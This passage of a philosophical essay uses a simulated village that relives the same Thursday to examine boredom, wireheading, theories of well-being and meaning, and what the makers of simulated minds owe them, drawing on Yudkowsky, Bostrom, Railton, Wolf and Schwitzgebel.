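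The mechanism is a trade-off between exploring (trying things to find out how good they are) and exploiting (using the best thing found so far). The result can be lopsided, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a mind has 1,000 days to live. Each new kind of day has a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the mind can repeat any day it has tried with exactly the same value. It tries k different days and then repeats the best one until the end.

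The k trial days are worth ½ each on average, or k/2 in total. On average, k random values split the line from 0 to 1 into k + 1 equal gaps, so we can expect the best of them to lie one gap below 1, at k/(k + 1). The mind lives that day for the remaining 1,000 − k days. Its expected total is

k/2 + (1000 − k) · k/(k + 1).

| Days of exploring | Expected value of the best day found | Days spent repeating it | Expected total |
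|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 990 | 905 |
| 44 | 0.978 | 956 | 956.8 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 800 | 896 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0 | 500 |

The total stops rising when 1001/(k + 1)² equals ½, so (k + 1)² = 2,002 and k is about 43.7. The mind therefore does best to explore for 44 days and then repeat the best one 956 times. With a longer future, it spends more days exploring but a smaller share of its life. If it had a million days, it would try about 1,413 and repeat the best one for the other 99.86% of the time. A cleverer mind would decide when to stop as it went, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. With 1,000 days, it would stop as soon as it found a day worth roughly 0.97, which would take about 33 days on average, so it would repeat itself even more.

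We can add boredom to the model by subtracting q from the value of every repeated day. The best number of trials, k, then satisfies (k + 1)² = 1001/(½ − q). If q is 0.4, the mind explores for 99 days and still spends nine tenths of its life repeating one day. If q is 0.5 or more, a repeat is never worth more than the average fresh day, so the mind never repeats a day. In this model, boredom makes little difference to how the mind lives unless it subtracts nearly as much as an average day is worth.

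Unlike Ines, Yudkowsky's repeating mind lacks boredom and knows what it is doing. Ines has an ordinary human dislike of monotony, but because of the reset, nothing ever triggers it. The mind also looked for the best day before settling on one, whereas nobody in the village chose Thursday, and the builders may not have compared it with other days.

### What counts as the same thing again

Some repetition doesn't bore anyone. In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from 2009, Yudkowsky points out that we don't tire of breathing, and that we wouldn't want to get bored with changing our beliefs when the evidence changes. He suggests that we need novelty at a middle level, between the basic processes that keep us going and the general aims and habits of thought that make us who we are. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever falls at this middle level, and slightly changing the colour of the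 pixels each time wouldn't help. Ines's Thursday also falls there, with its particular quarrel and hole in the boat.

He says the video game becomes boring because it has stopped teaching the player anything. He treats something as new when it contains a learnable part that earlier insights haven't covered. Whether a day in the village is new by that test depends on which insights count as earlier. In run 1,000, Ines works out how to fit an awkward plank, which she didn't know how to do when she woke up. Her day is as new as it was in run 1 if only the insights she now has count, but completely old if anything she once learned counts.

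*Value is Fragile* points towards the second answer. In it, Yudkowsky describes a mind that feels it is constantly meeting incredible novelty when it isn't, and he calls its future dull and repetitive. That mind also has no real discoveries, friends or lovers, only the feelings they would produce. Ines, by contrast, really does fit the plank and help her brother. Her feeling of novelty is mistaken only about whether these things have happened before. Somebody who objects to the village on Yudkowsky's grounds therefore needs to explain why that one mistake is so serious when the rest of her experience is accurate.

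One of Yudkowsky's examples makes the answer harder. He imagines a conscious chess program that happily plays a different game each time. Then it becomes able to see its own workings, and watches the same position evaluator and sorting routine run repeatedly. The chess hasn't changed, but the program might now find its whole life repetitive. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen to us, and he suggests that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt some levels of its workings from boredom. If it's reasonable for the chess player not to be bored by its code, we need a reason why Ines shouldn't ignore a repetition that is even further from anything she can perceive. The most likely reason is that her life is made of days and not of code, so she loses something by never reaching Friday that she wouldn't lose if a subroutine she can't see kept repeating.

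### Is boredom only useful?

The simplest reply to Yudkowsky is that boredom is a tool. It stops animals from wasting time on activities that no longer benefit them, and we could do without it in a world where we no longer needed to discover anything. Yudkowsky agrees that boredom evolved because it made us explore, but he argues that we now want novelty for its own sake, just as people enjoy sex even when they are using birth control.

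Where a value came from doesn't determine whether it's worth keeping. Evolution presumably gave parents their love for their children because it helped the children survive, and nobody suggests that parents should give it up once the children are safe. The reply does show that a defender of boredom can't rely on its usefulness. In the village, the exploring that boredom prompts is useless, because by midnight Ines forgets anything she finds out.

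Other critics think boredom is so useful that any competent mind would have it, since an agent that gets stuck in a rut will fail at almost anything it tries. The arithmetic suggests that boredom is useful for 44 days. After that, most of the searching is done and more exploration is of little use, but humans would still want steady variety. A changing world would restart the search, but only briefly. If all the values were redrawn every 1,000 days, the mind would explore for 44 days out of each 1,000 and repeat itself for the other 95.6% of the time.

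The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the wish is as widespread as Yudkowsky supposed. Commenting on the essay about boredom, he asked whether it described the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that if they want a new car every year, it's for the status, not to learn something from it. Yudkowsky answered that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, and asked whether these people eat the same food every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema.

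The village lies outside the range of lives Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Hanson's contented winners show that people vary a great deal in how much novelty they want, but Yudkowsky is right that even the most settled of them have far more variety than an exact loop offers. The winners also remember last year, which Ines can't, so their tolerance for routine isn't evidence about what a reset would do to them.

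A related difficulty is that some people accept endless repetition after thinking about it. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that various friends of his would be content to repeat the best experience over and over, or to live in experience machines, though he admits that he moves in strange circles. If losing boredom destroys nearly all value, a future built on his friends' ideals would be almost worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Carlsmith notes that they might change their minds after further reflection, but that nobody has shown they would. His observation doesn't prove that repetition is harmless, but it does make it hard to assume that all humane judges share a fixed dislike of it.

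### Editing boredom out

Two posts on the online forum LessWrong debate whether we should remove boredom if we could. *Utopic Nightmares* imagines a future where people almost completely control their surroundings and minds. Boredom has helped us make progress, but the post argues that further progress may eventually bring too little benefit to justify being less than perfectly happy. At that point, we might edit boredom out or let people choose when to feel it. The post argues that this should not alarm us because we already manage our emotions, for instance by avoiding people who make us miserable. It adds that if losing unpredictability made life less exciting, we could change that too.

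As the last move shows, someone using the method can edit any feature of our minds that makes the proposed future unattractive until it no longer does. Someone who used the method on the village would never find a reason against the loop, however bad the loop was.

*Against Against Boredom* replies with a toy theory of an agent that chooses actions to increase V, the number of future states it thinks it can reach. V is zero if the agent is dead. The agent feels a reward R equal to the latest change in V plus a constant c. Suppose V goes from 100 to 120 to 150 and then stays there. If c is 0, the agent feels rewards of 20 and 30, and then 0 at every later step. If c is −5, it feels 15 and 25, and then −5 at every later step. The post suggests that humans have a negative c, which is why it feels so bad when our options stop growing.

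Changing c from −5 to 5 would turn 1,000 steps of standing still from −5,000 units of feeling into 5,000, but V would still be 150. The post objects to removing boredom because the change improves how the agent feels without improving its situation. It also compares the negative constant to simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse position to avoid getting stuck on a small hill when a higher one is nearby. The post recommends leaving boredom alone until we're sure why we have it.

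On this theory, the loop achieves the same result without changing c, because the builders have falsified the information Ines relies on. She believes that Friday, Saturday and her daughter's adult life are all still ahead of her, so her estimate of V stays high. Very few futures are actually open to her, because every evening leads back to the same morning. But her rewards depend on her estimate, so she feels fine.

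Counting reachable states isn't convincing as a theory of well-being, though, and the post presents it only as a rough guide to its author's feelings. A refugee with no home may have more possible futures than a farmer with a home, but most of those futures may be worse. Ines's lost futures matter because some of them contain things she cares about, not because of their number.

In the replies, the proposal's supporter argued that boredom makes us chase good feelings, since we put up with bad periods partly for the good feeling that follows, and that without boredom we might pay more attention to V. Another reader answered that the only way to know you have reached the highest point is to walk a long way from it and look. The 1,000-day example gives a rough estimate of how much more searching could add. After 44 trials the expected best day is worth 0.978, so a perfect day would add only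 0.022 to each remaining one. A mind that has searched properly therefore loses little by stopping, provided that novelty has no value of its own. This applies to the village only if its builders tried many other days before settling on Thursday.

Someone who does value novelty for itself may go to the opposite extreme. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* considers existing in a steady state, or in a repeating finite set of states, morally equivalent to death, because he values creativity for its own sake. This can't be right as it stands. If Tomas's repeating day with the kidney stone were no worse than death, he would have no reason to hope the operators would switch the machine off. The view also implies that an immortal's life would be morally equivalent to death even if it took trillions of years to repeat. A more defensible claim is that repetition takes away one important good and leaves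 others, such as the pleasure of the swim.

### Bostrom's kinder view of bliss

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what would be left to live for if technology had solved every practical problem. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he treats safe wireheading as the worst that could happen to people in such a world, and urges readers not to dismiss it by reflex. We judge it by drugs and pornography, which are poor approximations. Good wireheading could let someone walk through the woods at sunrise feeling a mixture of a parent's emotions at the birth of a first child and Einstein's excitement at the first signs of relativity, then feel a completely different mixture in the afternoon.

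Engineers could also add a sense of deep meaning, so nobody would need to feel that such a life was empty. The remaining worry is that these feelings would be a kind of cheating. Bostrom suggests activities for people with increasingly strict standards about what counts as cheating. They could appreciate great art with minds improved for the purpose, or climb Everest without help even though a machine could carry them up. Those who need to make a difference to somebody could take part in sports that their community cares about, or keep a promise to a dead grandmother.

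By several of these standards, Ines isn't cheating, because she really does mend the boat and make up with her brother. In that respect her Thursday compares well with a programmed sunrise, even if the sunrise is more intense.

Bostrom also distinguishes value that repetition can use up from value that renews. A few decades of study might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare, but he suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier. If he is right, Ines's breakfast and swim keep their value across the runs.

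However, Bostrom isn't defending anything like an exact loop. He compares life in a civilisation that has stopped developing to a living kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing while the rules stay fixed. He suggests that people who ran out of art could adjust what they find interesting so that they notice finer and finer distinctions. Yudkowsky uses nearly the same idea as a warning in his essay on boredom. He imagines aliens who never get bored because a slightly different shade of pixel strikes them as new, and expects us to find their civilisation extremely dull. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether becoming more like the aliens would be a solution or a loss, and no fact about how the aliens feel could settle the disagreement.

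Someone who agrees with Bostrom will reject the claim that wireheading is unacceptable, at least when it's safe, varied and really enjoyable. But Bostrom bases his argument on how good the experiences are, not on the fact that blissful people won't complain. Anyone who accepts this argument should therefore defend the village by pointing to the quality of its days, and shouldn't count the villagers' lack of complaints as extra support.

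### From a day to a single moment

We can also compare the village with wireheading by trying to turn the first into the second, shortening the loop step by step. Suppose the machine always runs for 1,000 days, but the operators repeat a shorter and shorter piece of Thursday, and every piece contains pleasure at the same rate.

| Repeated stretch | Runs in 1,000 days | What Ines does in it | Could she object if somebody told her? |
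|---|---|---|---|
| The whole day | 1,000 | Mends, swims, quarrels, makes up | Yes |
| An hour at supper | 24,000 | Apologises for a quarrel she remembers | Yes |
| One second at supper | 86,400,000 | Hears a word of her brother's reply | No, there is no time |
| A single state | None to count | Nothing | No |

A hedonist who simply adds up pleasure will see no difference between the first three rows. The fourth is doubtful even for a hedonist, because nothing changes in a single state and an experience probably takes time. The moment in version D must therefore last for some time, perhaps a fraction of a second, or there would be no pleasure to repeat.

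The most important change in the last column comes somewhere between a loop of an hour and a loop of a second. The defence of the village against the comparison with wireheading relied entirely on Ines remaining a competent judge who merely lacks a fact. In a one-second loop, the operators haven't altered her mind, so she has the same values and intelligence as in the standard case. But nobody can explain anything to her in a second, and she couldn't finish a thought about it if they did. A loop too short for her to form a judgement leaves her with an ability she can never use, so she is as unable to object as a wirehead.

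That doesn't yet make the one-second loop wireheading, which means producing satisfaction without changing what the satisfaction is about. Whether it is wireheading depends on what each of Ines's pleasures is about and whether the loop still contains it. The warmth of the water on her skin fits into a second or two, and a joke needs perhaps half a minute. Her relief at making up with her brother is about a quarrel and an apology, but the hour at supper includes only the apology, because the quarrel is now part of the saved state. In the one-second loop the apology is in the saved state too, so the operators produce her relief by loading a mind that is already relieved.

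As the loop gets shorter, therefore, different pleasures become wireheading at different lengths, the simplest ones last. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay in favour of engineered bliss, distinguishes fast euphoria, which people get from stimulants or from expecting something great to happen, from slow euphoria, which they get from a massage or from hugging someone they love. A hug isn't wireheading even in quite a short loop, because the other person is there the whole time. Expecting something great becomes wireheading sooner because the thing expected never arrives, although the feeling may be just as strong.

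We might reply that a pleasure can be about the past. An old man who smiles at the memory of his wedding isn't a wirehead. Neither is Ines at supper, if the quarrel really took place before the operators saved her state. She is then enjoying a real reconciliation, and the only strange thing is that she can never do anything else. But if the builders wrote the quarrel into her memory, her relief is about something that never happened, and the comparison with wireheading is much stronger. The same is true of the natives of version B when they take pleasure in childhoods that nobody lived.

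Shortening the loop is persuasive partly because each step is small. The forum discussion *Natural wireheadings formal request* contains a similar series of steps. If you would swap the pleasure of scratching an itch for something that felt even better in an improved body, and then swap that for a single enormous pleasure that never stopped, the question is what would keep you from becoming orgasmium, matter arranged to feel bliss and do nothing else. One participant replied that besides actions and the pleasure they bring, a person can also value choosing, planning and solving problems, or variety itself.

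The same reply works here. Planning takes time, and the operators remove some of that time at every step, so a judge can accept the repeating day and reject the repeating second without naming the exact point where he changed his mind. It is hard to construct a thought experiment without such losses. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a machine that gives maximal pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life. People who refuse it are refusing a life with plenty of time but nothing to do, so their refusal isn't evidence that they would refuse Ines's Thursday.

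The same reasoning applies to longer loops. If an hour is worse than a day because less of Ines's life fits into it, then a day is worse than a week that includes the launch of the boat, and a week is worse than 40 years in which her daughter grows up. The defender of the village has to admit that Thursday is too short for some of what Ines values most. Her pride in her daughter at breakfast is about the years spent bringing her up, and those years can't fit into a one-day loop any more than the quarrel can fit into one second of supper.

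## Whether an outsider's objection counts when nobody inside objects

A day is too short to bring up a child, but Ines never complains, because she thinks she has years. Somebody outside could complain for her. Suppose the operators let an inspector, Ruth, watch 30 runs in a row from the control room. She finds the first one charming. By the tenth she knows the quarrel by heart, and after the thirtieth she tells the operators that the village is horrible. They answer that nobody who lives there agrees with her.

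Ruth could mean any of four things by "horrible":

- The life is bad for the people who live it.
- The world is worse for containing such a life, even if it is good for everyone in it.
- The makers have wronged somebody by building the loop, putting people in it or hiding it from them.
- She can't bear to watch it.

The defence the operators need depends on what Ruth objects to. If she thinks the life is bad for Ines, they can point to the quality of Ines's Thursday and to what she would have had instead. That won't help if Ruth thinks they have wronged Ines, because people can wrong somebody without leaving her worse off. A neighbour who takes your car while you sleep and returns it with a full tank has still wronged you. If Ruth thinks the village makes the world worse, the operators have to argue about what makes a world good, and Ines's contentment is only part of the answer. If Ruth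 just finds the village distressing to watch, they can reply that she is free to stop watching.

### From disgust to harm

Ruth's most likely mistake is to draw a conclusion about Ines's well-being from her own disgust. Nothing in the village changed between Ruth's first viewing and her thirtieth. The day feels stale to Ruth because she remembers earlier runs, which Ines doesn't.

A colleague who walked in during run 31 might enjoy what he saw, but his pleasure would be no better a guide than her disgust, since he wouldn't know that Friday never comes. People's feelings also depend on how the villagers are displayed. If the control room showed each one as a green dot, few visitors would feel anything, even about Tomas and his kidney stone. Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo proposed in 2025 that makers should design artificial beings so that people's emotional reactions to them fit the beings' real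 capacities and moral status. Showing conscious villagers as green dots would violate that standard, as would putting a weeping face on a program that felt nothing.

Disgust can still be the first sign of a real problem. Leon Kass, writing against human cloning in 1997, argued that repugnance sometimes expresses wisdom we can't fully put into words. He also conceded that revulsion isn't an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. Ruth may have been disturbed by the hole reappearing in the boat, or by the thought that the girl at breakfast will never be a day older. If so, she has an objection about Ines and her daughter, and can argue for it without mentioning her disgust. If she searches for a long time and finds no such objection, her disgust is a reason to stop watching the village, but not to stop the simulation.

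### Who can say what is good for a villager?

If Ruth does mean that the life is bad for the people living it, she and the operators disagree about how far what is good for a person can differ from what that person cares about.

Railton held that whatever is good for someone in itself must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Denying this, he wrote, would mean accepting an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement the resonance constraint. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, explains its appeal with the example of Ann, whose job bores her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that her job, family and religion are good for her because such things are good for most people.

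Ronald Dworkin defended a related view in *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990). He thought nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it, so other people's love doesn't improve the life of a misanthrope who considers it worthless.

Ruth can still object to the loop under these views. Railton's constraint concerns what would attract Ines if she knew the facts, so the operators can't rely on her ignorance. Ruth can say that the loop deprives Ines of Saturday's launch and of her daughter's growing up, both of which Ines already wants. Her objection would be weaker if she said that each Thursday would be more precious if it happened only once. That would be a loss to Ines only if she would care about it when well informed, and she might not.

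Other villagers care about different things. Aksel is 84, plays the accordion after supper and has no plans beyond that. The messenger convinces him that the day repeats, and he says that one good Thursday is plenty. If he would still say so after considering all the relevant facts, both Railton's constraint and Dworkin's view make it hard for Ruth to claim that he is missing something.

Dworkin's view has a problem if Aksel changes his mind. Suppose he accepts the loop at noon, but by ten to midnight he would like Friday to come. If the messenger comes in every run, then after 1,000 runs Aksel has endorsed the loop 1,000 times and rejected it 1,000 times. We usually give more weight to a later opinion because the person has had longer to think. But the reset erases Aksel's later opinion, and he accepts the loop again at noon in the next run.

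Objective-list theorists such as Hooker reject at least the strict form of the constraint. On their view, a man who wants no achievements can still be worse off without any. Bramble rejects it too, although he is a hedonist. In one of his examples, a grumpy old man in 1964 disapproves of the Beatles and wants not to enjoy them, but finds himself tapping his toes to *Please Please Me*. In another, a retired colonel who thinks love is weakness begins to feel it when his long-lost daughter gets in touch, and wishes with his whole being that he didn't. Bramble thinks the song does the old man some good, and the colonel's feelings could be the best thing that ever happens to him.

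These are good counterexamples to the claim that we must approve of whatever benefits us. But they support Ruth's view less than they seem to. Both men feel the benefit, so the examples don't show that something can be good for Aksel if he neither wants it nor would ever enjoy it.

Bramble also suspects that some philosophers accept the constraint because they confuse it with the idea that we shouldn't force people to live in ways they haven't chosen. Ruth could be right that Friday would be good for Aksel, as the daughter's return was for the colonel, and still have no right to impose it on him.

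Fanciullo agrees that the strict constraint is too demanding. Babies, cats and dogs can't value anything in the required sense, so the constraint would imply that nothing is good for them. It would also imply that somebody who spent her life dancing, reading and enjoying herself, but didn't value enjoyment, was no better off than if she had spent it staring blankly at a wall. Fanciullo proposes a weaker constraint, which hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists could all accept. Under it, something can be good for a person only if she has some positive feeling in connection with it, but she needn't value the thing itself.

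This weaker constraint seems about right for the village. Ruth can speak for a baby who will be four months old in every run, because the baby would delight in learning to walk even though it can't yet want to. She can speak even more confidently for Ines and her daughter. She can say less for Aksel, unless he would enjoy something about Friday once it came.

### Sisyphus and the boat

A person can also love an activity that seems pointless to everyone else. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and it rolls back down every time he reaches the top. In *The Meaning of Life*, Taylor (1967) treats this as a perfect picture of a meaningless existence. He argues that the work is meaningless because nothing comes of it, and that it would be just as meaningless if the stone were a pebble or if Sisyphus pushed a new stone each time. If the stones stayed at the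 top and became part of a beautiful, lasting temple, his labour would have a point.

Taylor then supposes that the gods put a substance into Sisyphus's veins that makes him long to roll stones. Nothing else changes, but Sisyphus now gets to do exactly what he wants forever. At first Taylor says this desire is irrational and the work is as meaningless as before. Later he decides that it may give Sisyphus the best kind of meaning available. If Sisyphus finished his temple, he would have nothing left to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor thinks would be infinitely boring. He concludes that the meaning of a life comes from within, from having something to do and the will to do it.

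Ines's boat is much like Sisyphus's stone, since the hole is back every morning. On Taylor's final view, this needn't trouble anyone, because Ines wakes with a task she wants to do, and nobody had to drug her to make her want to do it.

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, disagrees with Taylor about the contented Sisyphus. She thinks a life has meaning when someone loves things that are worthy of love and engages with them actively. She can imagine only two ways the drug could make stone-rolling fulfilling. Either it deludes Sisyphus into seeing something in the work that isn't there, or it dulls his mind so that he no longer notices how futile it is. Either way, he is worse off in one respect than before, even if he is happier. Wolf allows that people may disagree about whether he is better off overall, but even those who would rather be the happy Sisyphus than the miserable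 one may agree it would be better not to be Sisyphus at all.

Having a good effect isn't enough for meaning either. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's rolling stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. She doubts this makes his life any more meaningful if he doesn't know or care about it.

Most of Ines's Thursday does well by Wolf's standard. Wolf's own examples of acting out of love include visiting her brother in hospital and staying up to sew her daughter's butterfly costume, and much of Ines's day is similar. She isn't deluded about what her daughter and brother are worth, and nobody has dulled her mind. The exception is her morning's work on the boat, which she finds fulfilling partly because she wrongly expects the boat to be afloat on Saturday. If the work takes four of her 18 waking hours, Wolf's diagnosis of Sisyphus fits those four hours but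 not the rest of the day.

Hooker would still count the pleasure of those four hours in full. He argues that innocent pleasure benefits people even when its source is trivial or they are mistaken about it. Wolf says only that fulfilment of this kind is defective and less desirable than fulfilment with a fitting source. Both can therefore agree that Ines gets something out of her morning and would get more if the launch took place.

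Wolf offers no theory of objective value and no reliable procedure for finding out which activities have it, so outsiders who apply her standard have to decide a lot for themselves. Ruth can say with some confidence that caring for a child is worthwhile. But if she tells Aksel that playing the accordion isn't, she may only be expressing her own dislike of it.

### What Ruth knows that Ines doesn't

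Ruth's knowledge of the reset isn't enough for her opinion of the village to overrule Ines's. A doctor who has seen a scan knows more about a tumour than the patient does. That gives him authority about the tumour and the likely effects of each treatment, but not about whether six extra months are worth the side effects, which depends on what the patient cares about.

We can sort out which facts in Ruth's notebook matter to Ines by asking whether a well-informed Ines would want anything different for herself because of them. It matters a great deal that the reset comes at midnight, because this affects nearly everything she plans. It probably doesn't matter to her that this is run 613 and not run 614, and the make of the computer doesn't matter to her at all.

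Railton's test for what is good for Ines asks what an informed Ines would want for her actual self. Zhuang (2025) objects to the test in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, but points out that it makes facts about Ines's good independent of anybody's opinion. So even on a theory that ties a person's good to what she would want, Ruth could be right about Ines's good while Ines is wrong. Ruth would be right because she had correctly predicted what an informed Ines would want, and Ruth's own preferences wouldn't matter.

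An objective-list theorist can give the missing knowledge more weight. Hooker ranks self-knowledge highly and holds that it benefits you more if the facts are also true of everyone else. The reset is a fact about Ines, her daughter and everyone she has ever met, so on his view her ignorance of it is a considerable loss. But this is an objection to the villagers' ignorance, and Ruth would need a further argument to object to the repetition itself.

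Wolf suggests another reason an outside view can matter to people inside. We tend to look at ourselves from the outside, and we want our lives to seem worthwhile from there. She connects this with our wish not to be alone, which we can't satisfy just by believing that we have company. If Ines shares this interest, it matters to her whether an impartial observer could admire what she does. Ruth is a poor judge of that while she is sick of Thursday, but she could admire the way Ines makes up with her brother, and she might pity her for the boat.

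### Someone who finds us repetitive

An outsider could say about our lives much of what Ruth says about the village. Vela, an imagined outsider, will live for 2.3 million years, so an 80-year human life is about as small a part of her life as one day is of ours. She watches a baker get up at four in the morning 12,000 times over 40 years, in an ordinary town where no day repeats. She finds it unbearable and wonders why he doesn't object.

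Taylor encourages us to take Vela's view, at least for a while. He describes a busy street where people hurry to shops and offices to do what they did yesterday, so that they can do it again tomorrow. Most of this work goes to supporting homes and raising children who will do the same. He thinks our lives look like Sisyphus's from a distance, except that we leave the stone to our children. He compares us with the glow-worms in the caves of New Zealand. They spend months trapping insects so that they can become winged adults, which have no mouths and breed and die within a day or two. But he thinks even their lives would look entirely different if we could see them from within.

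The baker could tell Vela that she has missed most of what happened. During those 12,000 mornings he trained three apprentices, buried his father and learned to make rye bread. Ines can't give Ruth this answer, because there are no differences between runs for Ruth to miss. So the comparison doesn't show that the loop is as good as an ordinary life.

It does show that an observer's boredom can't make a life worse for the person living it. If it could, astronomers who discovered Vela tomorrow would also discover that all our lives were going worse than we thought. Anyone who finds that absurd should also reject the idea that Ruth's boredom with the village makes the villagers' lives worse.

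Vela might have a better complaint, that the baker will die before he can meet his grandchildren's grandchildren or finish anything that takes 500 years. He may well agree and wish he had longer. If so, he would be accepting an outsider's criticism of his life because it mentions something he wants. Ruth can criticise the loop in the same way by mentioning Saturday.

### Is the world worse for containing the village?

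Ruth may concede that Thursday is good for the villagers and still wish that the village didn't exist. To find out what she thinks of the village itself, we have to set aside its makers and her own reaction to watching it. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos* (2023) suggests a way to do this. He asks what we should hope exists on a planet we will never interact with, on the far side of the galaxy. A pessimist would hope for a sterile rock, because rocks don't suffer. Schwitzgebel expects most readers to hope for life, especially a world with families, art and philosophy, despite the cruelty and disappointment that would come with them.

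Suppose the distant planet has a village like Ines's, which a law of nature returns to the same morning every midnight. Nobody made it, and nobody outside will ever see it. If Ruth would still prefer a rock, she has to explain what is so bad about a place where nearly everyone has a good day. If she would prefer the village, but would like it best if Friday came, she thinks only that the world could have been better, which is a reason to improve the village rather than get rid of it.

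Ruth might answer that a human life has a value of its own, which the loop violates. Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* that most people on both sides of the abortion debate believe in something like this. On his argument, rights and interests alone can't explain people's views on abortion, so they must also believe that human life is intrinsically valuable, or sacred. A review in The New York Review of Books compares this value to an unseen planet that astronomers infer from the movements of the planets they can see. Ruth could say that the years of care that made Ines who she is are wasted if they only ever lead to the same Thursday.

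Dworkin also wanted people to decide for themselves about matters of intrinsic value. If Ruth follows him, she should ask the operators to tell the villagers about the loop and let them choose, rather than ask the operators to decide for the villagers based on her own view of what is sacred.

She may also have described her objection wrongly. In *The values of life*, den Hartogh (1997) argues that Dworkin fails to distinguish two ways something can have value for a person. The person may desire it or find it pleasant, or it may contribute to their well-being whether or not they do. If the waste of Ines's upbringing is bad because Ines never gets to use what she has learned, it's bad for Ines. The objection then belongs with Ruth's objections about the villagers' well-being, and the answer will differ from one villager to the next.

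### Creating a loop and ending one

The same loss can occur whether or not anybody is to blame. Hooker says that Jill would lack autonomy if Jack severely restricted her important options or controlled her value judgements, and that a brain injury could do the same to her judgements. She has less autonomy in either case, but only Jack has wronged her. If a fault in the machine traps the village in Thursday, Ines loses Friday and nobody has wronged her yet. An engineer who finds the fault and decides not to make an easy repair is more open to blame, although she didn't cause it.

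Makers who set out to build a loop are responsible for it from the start. They may defend version B, in which the villagers are natives, by saying that these people would otherwise never have existed. The philosopher Gregory Kavka tested this kind of defence in 1982 with the example of a couple in a slave-owning society who had planned to have no children. A rich man pays them to conceive a child and hand it over to him as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not have existed without the bargain. Most people still think the couple did something terribly wrong. The village is far kinder than slavery, but the makers' defence is the same, and Kavka's case shows that it isn't enough.

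If we think the couple acted wrongly, we would want to free the child, not kill him. If the makers don't build a village, Ines never exists and loses nothing, so even a moderate objection could be reason enough not to build it. Once she exists, she has a daughter, a brother and plans for the weekend, and switching off the machine would take all of them away from her. Schwitzgebel's goldfish would lose good experiences if we stopped it on its thousandth circuit, although it would have lost nothing if we had never built the pool.

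"Stop the loop" can mean several things, and Ruth should say which she wants. Suppose that 500 runs are over, the machine has power for another 500 days, and every run counts in full. Suppose also that each new day would be worth 10 units to Ines, and that Tomas's kidney stone would trouble him for two more days and then pass, after which each day would be worth 10 units to him too. The table shows what the remaining time would be worth to each of them.

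| What the operators do at midnight | Ines | Tomas | Does Ines launch the boat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same Thursday again | 5,000 | −5,000 | No |
| Run Thursday again, giving the kidney stone to a random villager each time | 4,900 on average | 4,900 on average | No |
| Run Friday and the days after it | 5,000 | 4,960 | Yes |
| Save everyone's midnight state and pause | 0 for now | 0 for now | Perhaps later |
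| Switch the machine off for good | 0 | 0 | No |

Switching the machine off would be better for Tomas than running the same Thursday again, but much worse for Ines. Letting the simulation continue to Friday would be better for both of them than switching it off. An outsider who moves from "they should never have made this" to "turn it off" overlooks this option, which would remove most of her reasons for complaint.

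Varying the day would spread the bad luck, which matters a lot to Tomas, and make the village easier for Ruth to watch. But Ines still couldn't keep anything she gains while the reset continues. Taylor's remark about giving Sisyphus a new stone each time also applies to her.

Ending the loop for good would be right if every future open to the villagers were worse for them than having no future. That might be true if everybody in the village had Tomas's kidney stone and the operators could neither cure it nor let the simulation continue to Friday. If only Tomas is suffering, the operators should first try to help him, for instance by removing the stone from the saved morning state or by pausing only him.

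### What the makers owe the natives

In a 2015 paper on the rights of artificial intelligences, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that if we create beings with minds like ours, we will probably owe them more than we owe human strangers, because we made them and shaped their circumstances. They compare this to what parents owe their children. In one example, a man has built a robot with a human-like mind. It costs him $10 a month to maintain, and he decides he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful that it ever lived. Parents who said that to a child would horrify us, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think the man's answer is no better.

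For the natives of version B, this means at least a day that is worth living for everyone, including Tomas. It also means that the next day, Friday, should come if the makers can provide it. They don't have to promise endless life, which no parent can give. But if the machine has enough power for 1,000 days, Ines should have 1,000 successive days rather than the same day 1,000 times. The makers would need a serious reason to refuse her this, and wanting the village to stay the same isn't serious enough.

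The makers also owe the natives the truth, but they need to choose when to tell it. If a messenger tells Ines at noon and the operators reset her at midnight, she spends the afternoon distressed and then forgets what she learned. If the makers have already decided to let the village go on, they could wait until Friday morning to tell her that she has lived through Thursday hundreds of times. She could then remember the news, be angry about it and ask for something in return. If the makers can't run Friday, they have much less reason to tell her, although anyone who wanted to know anyway would have a fair complaint.

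If the operators offer residents Friday, they should also let people like Aksel stay in Thursday. They could continue the village for those who want to move on, and keep a copy of Thursday for anyone who still prefers the loop after learning the facts and having time to think. Aksel would then need other volunteers to join him, or have supper without most of his neighbours, and he might change his mind when he heard that.

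### What the makers owe the captives

The people in version C had lives before the village, and the makers took those lives from them. A pleasant Thursday doesn't excuse this. Letting the captives move on to Friday wouldn't be enough either, because they would still be living a life that somebody else chose for them. The makers should stop the loop, offer them their old lives back and compensate them for the time they lost.

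A captive may have said in advance what she wanted. *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) discusses Dworkin's example of Margo, who signed a document about her future care before she developed dementia. If a captive had once written that she would never want to live in a simulation, an outsider who told the operators this would be reporting her own objection, even though nobody inside the village now made it. Her case is easier than Margo's in one way. The makers can give the captive back her memories, if they kept a copy, and ask what she thinks now, but doctors can't restore the Margo who signed the document.

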